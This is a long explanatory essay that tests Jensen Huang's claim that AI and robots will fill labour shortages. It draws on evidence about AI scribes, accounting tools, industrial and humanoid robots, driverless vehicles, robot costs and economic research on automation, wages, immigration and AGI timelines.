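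Worldwide, far more people want jobs than there are vacancies. The International Labour Organization estimates that about 400 million people want paid work but don't have it. Many of them live in poor countries with young populations and can't legally move to the countries where employers want staff. Huang calls robots "AI immigrants" but skips over admitting human immigrants, which governments could choose to do, though many voters oppose it.

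Some countries will lose more workers than immigration is likely to replace. Japan's national projections show the population aged 15 to 64 falling from 75 million in 2020 to 45 million in 2070. South Korea's show a fall from 37 million in 2022 to fewer than 17 million in 2072. The United Nations expects China to lose about a quarter of its working-age population by 2050. Mario Draghi warned in his 2024 report on the European Union's competitiveness that the EU's workforce would be shrinking by nearly 2 million people a year by 2040.

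These losses won't leave an equal number of jobs empty, because a smaller population also buys less. Living standards depend on how many people work for each person who consumes. People of working age made up about 60 percent of Japan's population in 2020 and will make up about 52 percent in 2070. To keep output per person the same, each working-age person would have to produce 14 percent more, which takes productivity growth of less than 0.3 percent a year. South Korea would need about 0.9 percent a year, because its working-age share falls from 71 to 46 percent. Both rates are achievable without a billion robots, but they would use up growth that could otherwise have made people richer.

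Japan has also brought many more women and older people into work. Its working-age population has fallen by more than 13 million since 1995, yet almost 68 million people had jobs in 2024, a record. Employment can't keep growing this way forever, and pay has begun to rise, as it should in a shortage. Large unions won average raises of more than 5 percent in both 2024 and 2025, the biggest in over thirty years, though inflation offset much of the gain.

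The national averages also understate the problem in care. An aging country can import cars and close half-empty schools, but it needs more people to nurse and bathe the old while fewer people are of working age. If elderly South Koreans needed as much care per person as they do now, the share of the country's workers in care jobs would have to rise several times over, and higher pay could fill those jobs only by drawing workers from other employers. Care is the strongest case for Huang's argument about shortages, but the argument then depends on robots that can look after people, not just robots that can work in factories.

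## Can AI software and robots do the unfilled work today?

Robots can't yet do a care worker's job, where the case for them is strongest. Software can do more of the work of nurses and accountants, who spend much of their time writing and keeping records. Factories and trucking companies also have machines that can do some of the work, but far fewer of the newest ones earn money than the announcements suggest.

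### Clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to neither. Over two months, one scribe cut the time spent on each note by about 10 percent relative to the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which reduced the average time saved. They also reported occasional mistakes serious enough to matter for a patient's care.

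Larger rollouts have also saved modest amounts of time. Rotenstein and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2026 that clinicians at five academic medical centers who adopted an AI scribe spent about 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, 7,260 doctors used scribes in about 2.5 million visits, and the group estimated a total saving of 15,791 hours, or less than half a minute per visit. The total is about a year's work for eight full-time doctors.

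The effect on burnout looks larger. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians at six health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 52 to 39 percent after a month with a scribe. The study had no control group, and volunteers may be inclined to like a new tool. But Afshar and colleagues also found less burnout in a randomized trial with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, who saved about half an hour a day. If scribes help keep doctors in the job, that could ease a shortage more than the saved time does, but these studies were too short to show whether doctors stay.

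Doctors see few extra patients partly because many of them finish their notes at home in the evening. Saving them half an hour of that work improves their lives but doesn't open an appointment slot. For Huang's mechanism to work, clinics would have to change their schedules to turn the saved time into appointments, and some doctors would reasonably object.

Nearly all of this evidence is about doctors, but Huang's example was nurses. Cutting nurses' paperwork by an eighth would offset the officially projected shortage. The 10 percent saving at UCLA is close to that, but it may not carry over to nurses. They mostly fill in structured charts of vital signs, medicines and safety checks, and much of that information never comes up in conversation.

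### Closing the books

The best field evidence from accounting looks more impressive. In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI served 55 percent more clients a week. They also spent about 8.5 percent less of their time on routine data entry and put that time into work such as advising clients. Firms finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner with AI.

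AI probably didn't cause the whole 55 percent difference in clients, because busy accountants with many simple clients have the most reason to adopt it. Shifting 8.5 percent of someone's time also can't by itself produce an increase that large. If AI had caused all of it, a firm could serve the same clients with 35 percent fewer accountants. The faster monthly close is better evidence, but finishing a week earlier doesn't save a week of work, since accountants spend part of that time waiting for documents.

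Choi and Xie also found that ledgers became 12 percent more detailed, which helps managers see where money goes but doesn't show that the entries are right. In 2025 the software company Penrose had AI models close a real company's books month after month without an accountant's help. The best models were within about 1 percent of the correct balances at first but more than 15 percent off by the end of the year, because errors carried over from month to month. Newer models would surely do better, and an accountant who checked the results every month would stop most of the errors from accumulating.

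Accounting firms can therefore already use AI to do much of the work they struggle to hire for, as long as they have enough experienced people to check it.

### Five million ordinary robots

Factories have used robots since the 1960s. A typical industrial robot is an arm that stands in one place and repeats a programmed movement, such as welding a seam or moving parts into a machine. It does this very well when the same part arrives in the same position thousands of times a day.

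Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China. American factories installed almost 38,500, up 12 percent.

If each robot installed in the United States in a year did one person's job on each of two shifts, together they would cover 77,000 jobs, or 13 percent of the manufacturing vacancies the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in September. The real contribution is smaller, because some new robots replace old ones and many go to car plants that were already highly automated. The remaining vacancies are also likely to be in work that ordinary robots do badly, such as making small batches or handling cables and soft materials.

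Companies bought 117,500 mobile robots for transport and logistics in 2025, 21 percent more than the year before, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). They mainly move goods around warehouses, factories and other buildings. The figure comes from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true total is probably higher.

### How many humanoids have a job?

Humanoid robots are supposed to work where ordinary robots can't, because they fit into buildings designed for people and can switch between tasks. In January 2025 Huang called the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics "around the corner", and a year later he said it was "nearly here", Fortune reported. Nvidia announced in a press release that same week that the moment had arrived.

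Sales of humanoid robots are growing fast from a very low base. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Many buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers are among the most eager early users, but their trials use only a handful to a few dozen robots per plant.

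Estimates for 2026 disagree about how many humanoid robots are doing real-world work. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites the research firm IDC, which counted close to 25,000 shipments in the first half of the year and estimated that about 30 percent of them, or 7,500, went into such work. TechNode (2026) gives a lower total of 19,100 for the same period but says more than 70 percent, or over 13,000, went to industrial and commercial uses. The estimates may differ because IDC groups exhibition robots with those in laboratories and schools, while TechNode's commercial category could include robots that greet shoppers or dance at product launches.

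Hale (2026) estimates in *The Jobs Humanoid Robots Are Actually Taking in 2026* that only about 200 humanoid robots do steady paid labor. The estimate is rough and comes from a small technology site, but the records of the leading American company make it believable.

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that can carry 35 pounds. It moves plastic bins called totes, sorts items and feeds machines at customers such as the auto-parts maker Schaeffler. The Robot Report says that Digit has commitments from nine customer sites and that the robots have run for more than 65,000 hours in total. About 31 full-time employees would work that many hours in a year. New Market Pitch estimates in its *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* that 40 to 150 Digits exist, and it could verify heavy daily use at only two sites.

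One of those is a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the logistics company GXO has used Digit since June 2024. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reported that total in November 2025. It averages about 270 totes per weekday, which a person moving one a minute would finish in four and a half hours.

Robots from the company Figure loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. Sellers reports that they placed more than 90,000 parts. Figure said they ran for about 1,250 hours, which works out to roughly one part every 50 seconds. That is a useful pace, but 1,250 hours is only about seven months of one employee's time. Figure has since retired the robots, and BMW is now testing a different company's humanoid in Germany.

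IFR says that most current uses of humanoid robots are specialized and often need teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. A teleoperated robot doesn't reduce the number of workers an employer needs, but it could let someone in another country do the job that Huang would give to an "AI immigrant."

### What 95 percent means on a factory floor

Huang told No Priors that consumers are delighted with AI that works 90 percent of the time, but industrial customers care only about the 10 percent that fails and need 99.9999 percent reliability. He expected the core technology to reach perhaps 99 percent, and specialist suppliers such as Caterpillar to raise it to the level customers need.

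Nvidia introduced its newest robot model, GR00T 2, in November 2026. Older models learn to predict a robot's next movement from its camera images. GR00T 2 also predicts what the scene will look like afterward, so it can learn from videos of people as well as from robots. Nvidia trained it on about 403,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

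Nvidia announced at its Washington conference on 1 December that GR00T 2 succeeds 95 percent of the time after five demonstrations of a task, 권 reported. Docca (2026) explains in *Practice Makes Precise* that this is an average over 50 tasks, so the robot must have done worse on some. Huxiu adds that the average was 71 percent after one demonstration and 40 percent with none.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a robot that makes 1,000 moves in a shift.

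| Success rate | Source of the figure | Failures per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | GR00T 2, no demonstrations | 600 |
| 71% | GR00T 2, one demonstration | 290 |
| 95% | GR00T 2, five demonstrations | 50 |
| 98% | Digit moving totes at Schaeffler | 20 |
| 99% | Huang's hope for the core technology | 10 |
| 99.9999% | Huang's standard for industry | 0.001 |

A robot that met Huang's standard and worked one shift a day would fail about once every four years. To reach that standard from a 95 percent success rate, Nvidia and its partners would have to make failures 50,000 times rarer.

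The comparison is slightly unfair to GR00T 2, because Nvidia measured success on whole tasks rather than individual moves. If a task takes ten moves and one failed move ruins it, 95 percent success per task means about 99.5 percent per move. The robot would still fail about five of the 100 tasks in a shift, which is far from Huang's standard.

Robots can also correct some of their own mistakes. Nvidia connected GR00T 2 to a reasoning model that checks progress and steps in when, for example, a part falls. In tests on three kinds of toy, the robot assembled 97 or 98 out of 100, compared with 71 to 84 without the reasoning model. Retrying won't help if a part is bent or the first attempt broke something. Because failures aren't independent in this way, five attempts with a 95 percent chance of success each can't be assumed to raise the overall chance above 99.9999 percent, as they would if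 failures were independent.

A buyer would also need much more evidence than Nvidia has published. To be 95 percent confident that a robot meets Huang's standard, a tester would have to watch about 3 million moves in a row without a failure, which would take one robot 3,000 shifts. A hundred attempts at assembling a toy can show that a robot is promising, but they are too few to distinguish a 99 percent success rate from a 99.9999 percent one.

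Not every job needs such reliability, though. If a robot fails 50 times a shift and an attendant takes two minutes to fix each failure, the robot needs 100 minutes of help, so one person could look after four of them. If the failures are only dropped empty totes, the robot may be good enough to sell. But if each failure stops an assembly line for two minutes, the factory loses a fifth of the shift, and if the robot is lifting a patient, even one failure is too many. Huang's figure is right for the assembly line and the patient but too strict for the totes, which is probably why moving totes was among the first jobs humanoids got.

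GR00T 2's most valuable feature may be how quickly it learns. The five demonstrations take less than three minutes, and adapting the model takes about half an hour on one graphics card. Setting up an ordinary robot for a new product can take an engineer weeks. Foxconn is applying the model to server manufacturing, Siemens is evaluating it, and the robotics company Nexuni is testing it on laundry, but Docca gives no production figures for any of them.

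### Trucks and robotaxis

Driving is the most advanced kind of physical AI. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week. If a human driver averages two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, that is the work of more than 6,000 people. Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company has an interest in that result, but the sample is large and even a considerable error would not eliminate the difference.

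Freeways have proved harder. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from them after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026. According to Carscoops, it had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, and one still had no fix.

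A freeway ban affects driverless trucks more than robotaxis, because robotaxis can keep working on city streets while long-distance trucks need freeways. The whole truck fleet also runs the same software, so one flaw can take every truck off the road on the same day. When a human driver makes a mistake at a road closure, the company's other drivers can keep working. Companies that rely on driverless trucks to cover a shortage would therefore need some human drivers in reserve.

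Aurora, the best-known developer of driverless trucks, began commercial trips between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although the observer was not supposed to drive. By January 2026 Aurora had covered about 250,000 driverless miles and extended its routes west toward El Paso and Phoenix. It planned to start running trucks without observers later that year. A competitor, Kodiak, was already hauling sand with empty cabs on private roads in the Texas oil fields.

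A long-haul driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's total of 250,000 miles equals about two and a half years of one driver's work. That is also too few miles to show whether the trucks are safe. Trucks with human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 60 million miles, so even a dangerous system could easily drive that far without one.

Still, long-haul trucking suits automation unusually well. Federal rules allow a truck driver 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour rest, while a driverless truck can make the 1,000-mile trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix without a rest break. People could drive the trucks between the highway and the customer and be home at night. Long-haul jobs also have the highest turnover, so Huang chose a good example of work for robots, even though he misdescribed the shortage.

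### The price of a robot-hour

Agility's customers pay about $30 for each hour that Digit works, including its work cell and software, according to Komo's *Humanoid Robotics*. The site doesn't show a contract, so the figure is only a guide. A factory production worker's average pay is about the same, but benefits and payroll taxes bring the cost to roughly $43 an hour. Digit costs less per hour, but if it does 60 percent as much in that time as a person, the same work costs $50, not including the labor of picking up totes it drops.

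Trying out a robot is expensive too. Sellers reports that employers in Agility's trial program pay about $500,000, enough to pay a $43-an-hour worker for more than five years. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) cites the company's securities filing for net sales of $1.8 million, less than the price of four trials.

The machines themselves don't cost much. Humanoid robots sold for an average of $29,600 in the first half of 2026, although that includes many small models for schools and shows. If a robot lasted three years and worked 4,000 hours a year, its purchase price would come to about $2.50 per hour of work. Most of the expense comes from getting the robot to do something useful and paying people to watch it.

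Ordinary robots show the same thing. Suppose a factory pays $150,000 for a robot arm and its installation. Over ten years of two-shift work, the robot costs $3.75 an hour, far below typical American wages. If the factory changes its product after a year and has to start again, the cost is $37.50 an hour. A car plant can therefore fill an open job with a robot today, but a small machine shop that makes different parts every month often can't. A robot that learned a new job in half an hour would help the machine shop most, if it made few enough mistakes.

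Running a truck cost $2.26 a mile in 2024, and about $1 of that went to drivers' pay and benefits, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. A driverless truck can save some of the driver's share, depending on what its developer charges, but it saves nothing while the company pays an observer to sit in the cab.

### How soon the rest could follow

Employers can already use machines to draft notes and bookkeeping entries, weld and load identical parts, and carry goods across a warehouse. Driverless freight on a few highways in the American Southwest could become a viable business within a couple of years, if the trucks can handle road closures and police better than Waymo's cars did. Human drivers would still have to drive through mountain snow, make city deliveries and haul loads that need tying down.

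Forecasters are more cautious about humanoids. The research firm Gartner predicted in January 2026 that fewer than 20 companies would have them in production use in factories and supply chains by 2028. Marco Wang, a market analyst at Interact Analysis, does not expect the commercial turning point until after 2032. Tesla began building its Optimus robot on a production line this quarter, but Elon Musk does not expect to start selling it to other companies until around the end of 2027. The first ones sold will do industrial, dangerous or repetitive work.

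These dates could be too late, because the software is improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, completed 64.9 percent of simulated two-armed robot tasks in Anthropic's own tests, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version. But general models can be slow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on another simulated test but took an average of 18.6 seconds to compute each action. At that rate, computing 1,000 actions in a shift would take more than five hours.

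Robots are furthest from being able to do the work that aging countries need most. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56 percent of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. A comparison model without Figure's data on human behavior completed only 9 percent, so Figure has made real progress. But Figure didn't test making a bed with someone in it, which care workers have to do.

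## What happens to workers when employers automate because they lack staff?

Robots can't yet do most care work, but employers have often bought simpler machines because they couldn't find enough people. The best evidence on how this affected workers comes from nursing homes in Japan and farms in the United States. The machines didn't clearly push out the remaining workers in either place, but those workers don't seem to have gotten the raise that a shortage would normally bring.

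Whether robots replace workers can depend on whether the employer is short of staff. For example, say a factory has ten production lines that each need one welder and four other workers. It can find only eight welders, so two lines stand idle. Two welding robots would get those lines running and create eight jobs for other people without replacing any welders. If the factory already had ten welders, the same robots would replace two of them.

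But once the factory knows that its two robots work, it will replace the other eight welders too if a robot costs less than a welder. A shortage can explain why an employer buys its first machine, but how many more it buys depends on what machines and workers cost.

### Aging countries buy more robots

In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) tested whether countries install more industrial robots when they have fewer people of the usual age for factory work. They compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured aging as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. The measure runs past 2014 because companies expect to use a robot for about 12 years after buying it.

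The number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.9 to 5.1 in the half of the countries that aged faster, and from 0.4 to 1.9 in the other half. When the ratio of older to younger people rose by an extra 10 percentage points, a country typically added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers. Aging alone accounts for about 35 percent of the differences in robot adoption between countries. If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap between the two would have been half as large.

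Aging countries also tend to be rich and well educated, so Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for income, population, schooling and the initial age structure. A harder problem is that cause and effect could run the other way. If robots made factory jobs scarce, young people might emigrate and leave an older population behind. To rule this out, they predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later robot adoption couldn't have affected, and the estimate hardly changed.

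Two further checks support the link between aging and robot adoption. Aging before 1990 didn't predict robot purchases after 1993. Aging countries also didn't buy more computers or hand-operated machine tools, so they weren't simply buying more equipment of every kind. The result is convincing for factories, but it offers little evidence about care, where aging countries need workers most.

Their model also gives some support to Huang's idea of robots as "AI immigrants". When younger workers become scarce, their wages rise, which makes robots worth buying. In the model, robots that a country adopts for this reason can hold back the rise in wages but never push wages below where they started.

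However, the same robots are for sale abroad. Wages and employment can fall in a country that buys them because the technology has improved rather than because workers are scarce. The United States is aging more slowly than Germany or South Korea, so its workers face more of this risk than Huang's talk of shortages suggests.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japanese nursing homes are short of workers. Care employers advertise about twice as many jobs per applicant as the average Japanese employer. Yet in 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7 percent more than the average minimum wage. The government sets the prices homes charge, so a home can't raise its fees to pay its staff more.

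*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26 percent of which had at least one robot. The most common kind detects whether a resident has left the bed or fallen, others help staff lift people from a bed to a wheelchair, and none resembles a humanoid.

Homes that buy robots may also be better managed, so a simple comparison with other homes could mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies across Japan's 47 prefectures. Some prefectures planned to subsidize many robots and others none. The usual subsidy was half the price, up to about $1,000 per robot. Homes in the more generous prefectures were more likely to have robots, but the local labor markets were otherwise similar. If those homes also had different staffing, the robots were probably the reason.

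By this method, having robots increased the number of care workers by 28 percent and the number of nurses by 39 percent. The whole increase was in non-regular staff, who often work part-time or on temporary contracts and get fewer benefits. The number of regular staff seemed to fall, but that could be due to chance.

These increases are too large to take at face value. The average home had 42 care workers, so the estimates imply that a few bed monitors led it to employ about 12 more. But homes with robots didn't increase their revenue noticeably faster, and most homes were already nearly full. They probably couldn't have paid for so many more people unless several part-timers were sharing work that one full-time employee used to do. The survey didn't record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that the total amount of work may not have changed. A simple comparison that doesn't use the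 subsidies shows only 3 to 8 percent more staff at homes with robots. Stanford University (2026), where Eggleston works, describes the robots as helping "without necessarily displacing workers", and the staffing figures don't support a much stronger claim.

The finding on retention is more believable. About a third of the homes said they had trouble keeping staff, and robots made this less likely. Lifting people is hard on the back, and in a government survey 14 percent of those who had left care work gave back pain as a reason. Turnover also seemed lower in homes with robots, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the retention finding holds up, these robots ease the shortage mainly by making the job bearable enough for people to stay.

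The robots may also have held down pay. In a 2021 version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka reported that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses, and suggested that the work had become less of a burden. The 2026 abstract doesn't mention the wage result, so that result needs confirmation.

Residents mostly seem to have benefited. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure sores. Staff shifted their effort toward tasks that need a human touch. But in a research brief, they add that robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls. These are correlations, and better homes may simply buy more robots. A 2026 study by Tosaka and colleagues found that robots are most common in large homes with younger staff and plenty of other equipment, so the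 homes that struggle most to find staff may be the last to get robots.

### American farms after the Bracero program

In the 1960s the US government deliberately created a farm labor shortage. Since 1942, the Bracero program had brought Mexicans to work on American farms for a season at a time, nearly half a million a year at its height. The government ended the program in December 1964 to make farmers hire more Americans and pay them better.

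In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Clemens, Lewis and Postel tested whether losing braceros raised farm wages. If it did, wages should have grown faster in the six states where braceros had done more than 20 percent of seasonal farm work than in the 23 that had never had any. But between 1964 and 1969, wages rose by only about 14 percent in the six, compared with 21 percent in the 23, according to NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017). The number of Americans doing seasonal farm work didn't rise noticeably.

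Farmers changed their crops and machinery when they lost seasonal workers. If they had kept both the same, wages in a state that lost a third of those workers should have risen by about 13 percent, according to the model that Clemens and colleagues used. A machine that roughly doubled how many tomatoes each worker could harvest had existed since the late 1950s, but few California growers used it while they could hire braceros. They adopted it rapidly once the bracero program ended. Growers in Ohio, who hadn't depended on braceros, didn't make this switch.

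Farmers had no comparable machine for crops such as lettuce, asparagus and strawberries. Production of most of these crops fell in the affected states and stayed down.

Some workers did well where no machine was available. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) describes the economist Donald Wise's research on winter melons in California. Wise estimated that the end of the Bracero program raised wages by 67 percent and brought in many more American workers, although total employment fell by 22 percent. Melon prices rose by only 6 percent. An estimate for one crop doesn't overturn the results for whole states, but it suggests that the tomato harvester had a large effect on pay.

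A usable machine limits wages, because employers won't pay people more than it would cost to replace them. By the rough estimates given earlier, an American factory worker costs about $43 an hour, and the humanoid robot Digit would cost about $50 to do the same amount of work. A warehouse with similar labor costs that is short of staff could therefore spend up to $7 an hour more on each worker before robots became cheaper. If the robot's cost fell to $40, the warehouse would have no reason to raise pay, however many vacancies it had. When Huang presents robots as a cure for shortages, he leaves out that workers who keep their jobs can still lose their best chance of a raise.

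### Robots where workers weren't scarce

Most research on robots and employment looks at factories in general, including many that had no trouble hiring. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They predicted how many robots each area would get from its mix of industries, because car factories, for example, use far more robots than hospitals do. For each industry, they used the rate of robot adoption in Europe, so that local events in America wouldn't distort the prediction.

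They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.42 percent. The effect may have changed since. Eggleston and colleagues cite research by Chung and Lee, who used the same approach and found that robots' effect on local employment became positive in more recent years.

Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, but Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found no overall loss of jobs there between 1994 and 2014. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new jobs in services made up for it. Factory workers who already had jobs often stayed with the same employer and took on different tasks. Young people were affected most, because factories offered fewer jobs to new entrants.

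Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory could explain the contrast, since Germany was aging faster and had more reason to buy robots to replace retiring workers. But German workers also have more say in how companies use new machines, and they are trained differently. A comparison of two countries can't show which of these factors mattered most.

### Why a company can grow while its rivals shrink

Robots look much better for employment in studies of individual companies. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found in 2021 that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased their output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employed about 10 percent more people. These gains match Huang's prediction, but companies that didn't adopt robots lost jobs.

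Suppose two companies each make 1,000 chairs a year with 100 workers. One buys robots, needs 30 percent fewer workers per chair and cuts its price. The lower price raises total sales from 2,000 chairs to 2,200, and the company with robots now sells 1,600 of them. It needs 112 workers, so it hires 12. Its rival sells 600 chairs and needs 60 workers, so it lays off 40. The two companies together employ 28 fewer people, although a reporter who visited only the first would conclude that robots create jobs.

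Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found in 2020 that only 598 of 55,390 French manufacturers had adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but those 598 accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. The adopters added staff, mostly at the expense of competitors, and the overall effect on employment in their industries was negative.

Nursing homes may escape this problem, because Japanese homes can't cut prices to win residents from one another, and nearly all of them are full. But if robots make one home a nicer place to work, it may attract staff from a nearby home, which would ease its own shortage and worsen the other home's.

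### Can AI create jobs and relieve shortages at once?

Huang promises both more hiring and relief from labor shortages, but more hiring would worsen the shortages if companies want more of the workers they already can't find.

Suppose employers want 1,100 machinists but only 1,000 are available. Machines then take over 20 percent of the work, so the output that would have required 1,100 machinists now requires 880. What happens to the 1,000 machinists depends on how much production grows.

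| Growth in production | Machinists wanted | Compared with the 1,000 available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880 | 120 too many |
| 14% | About 1,000 | Balanced |
| 25% | 1,100 | 100 too few |
| 40% | 1,232 | 232 too few |

If production grows by less than 14 percent, the shortage ends but some machinists lose their jobs. If it grows by between 14 and 25 percent, the shortage shrinks and every machinist keeps a job, but employment doesn't rise because there is nobody left to hire. If it grows by more than 25 percent, the shortage becomes worse than it was before employers automated.

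Huang can still be right on both counts if machines do the work of one kind of worker and the new jobs go to another, as in the factory that lacked welders. Its two robots did work that no one was available to do, which created jobs for eight people with other skills. This is the best version of his argument, and he came close to it when he said that a lack of factory workers limits the whole economy. It holds only if people with those other skills are available, which is more likely when a shortage is confined to a few skills than when the whole workforce is shrinking.

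Machines can also make more people willing to do a job, as bed monitors and lifting aids may have done in Japanese nursing homes. A home can then employ more people and still have fewer vacancies.

Some of Huang's examples fail this test. The building boom needs electricians and plumbers, whom robots can't replace on a construction site, so AI increases the demand for them without increasing the supply. Goldman's estimate of 319,000 extra construction jobs from data centers is slightly larger than the number of construction vacancies in September. Without the boom, companies that build homes and schools would presumably find it easier to hire. Similarly, if AI did make hospitals want more radiologists, pay would rise and searches would take longer for years before the number of radiologists grew much, because training places are limited.

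### Retraining and moving

Workers could ease the mismatch by moving from automated jobs to ones that employers can't fill. But an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, a long time for a 50-year-old machinist with a mortgage. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at struggling companies in the 1980s. Years later, the workers still earned about 25 percent less than if they had kept their jobs.

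Training that prepares people for jobs in specific growing industries can help. In a 2022 review of randomized trials, Katz, Roth and colleagues found that such programs often raised participants' earnings by more than 10 percent. Most participants were low-paid workers whom the programs had screened for ability and motivation, so an experienced factory worker who didn't choose to change careers may gain less.

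The new jobs may also be far away. Huang attributes the shortage of truck drivers to nights away from home, but on No Priors he was pleased that electricians were being paid to travel, and compared their trips to his own business travel. A laid-off factory worker in Ohio may be as reluctant to leave home for a data-center site in Texas as to drive a long-haul truck. Clemens and colleagues found no sign that American farm workers moved between states in large numbers to replace the braceros.

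### Higher pay or more immigrants

Raising pay is most promising where a job pays badly for how unpleasant it is, as in Japanese care work. If wages make up 60 percent of a nursing home's costs, a 20 percent raise would increase its costs by 12 percent. Japan's government would have to allow higher prices, and taxpayers and people who pay care insurance premiums would bear most of the cost. In a country with a shrinking workforce, some of the extra care workers would come from other employers who need them.

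Human immigrants fill vacancies too, and they can already bathe a frail person or comfort someone with dementia. Their spending on rent and food also creates work for others, while a robot mainly creates work for the people who make and maintain it. Grabowski, Gruber and McGarry found in 2023 that immigration increased staffing in American nursing homes and improved care for some residents.

Employers treat robots and immigrants partly as alternatives. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research by Ethan Lewis, who found that American factories automated more in cities where fewer low-skilled immigrants arrived during the 1980s. Restricting immigration is therefore likely to lead to more robots where suitable ones exist, and to unfilled jobs or lost production where they don't. But in Japan, nursing homes with robots were more likely to have hired immigrants, though the robots don't seem to have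 been the reason. Homes that can't find enough staff may be trying both.

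## Does the argument hold if AI can do nearly everything people do?

Huang's case assumes that AI can't do every task in a job. In nearly every calculation so far, people kept some of the tasks, so rising sales gave employers a reason to hire. If AI could do all the tasks for less than a person costs, a company with rising sales would buy more AI instead of hiring people.

### God AI, AGI and a company worth a billion dollars

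Huang has given very different estimates of when such AI might arrive. On No Priors, he put God AI on a "biblical" or "galactic" timescale. But he told Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). In September 2026, he expected AGI within a few years and said that elements of it had effectively arrived, IANS reports.

These statements don't strictly conflict, because Huang was talking about different things. God AI would master every kind of information. Fridman had asked about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last, and said an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people use for 50 cents and soon forget. But he gave 100,000 such agents a zero percent chance of building Nvidia.

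Neither definition helps much in judging how AI will affect jobs. AI could take over all office work without becoming God AI, and one lucky app wouldn't show that AI can do a bookkeeper's job. The effect on jobs depends on when AI can do most of them as well as the people who have them, at a lower cost. Huang gave no date for that in any of these conversations.

He said in September that even after AGI arrives, companies can't connect to an AI service and "just sit back", because they will have to give the AI a purpose, context, relevant information and access to tools. That is probably true for the first few years, and it means work for people who know the company well.

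It doesn't take many people to supply a purpose. Huang told Fridman that he deliberately leaves his instructions at Nvidia vague so that 43,000 employees can improve on what he imagined. This explains well why Nvidia needs so many people with judgment today. But if AI became as good as they are at filling in vague instructions, Nvidia could pursue the same purpose without most of them.

Huang also told Fridman that the number of people who can code had gone from 30 million to perhaps a billion. He defined coding as telling a computer what to build, so a carpenter who describes a kitchen to an AI would count. By that definition, the number of coders could rise thirtyfold while software companies employ fewer programmers.

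### How much AI does without help

OpenAI measures how much of its own researchers' work AI agents can do alone. It estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

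OpenAI, which sells these agents, warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give them. If researchers learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. If they chose harder tasks, the agents improved more than the success rate shows. METR, an outside evaluator, also sees fast progress. In its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

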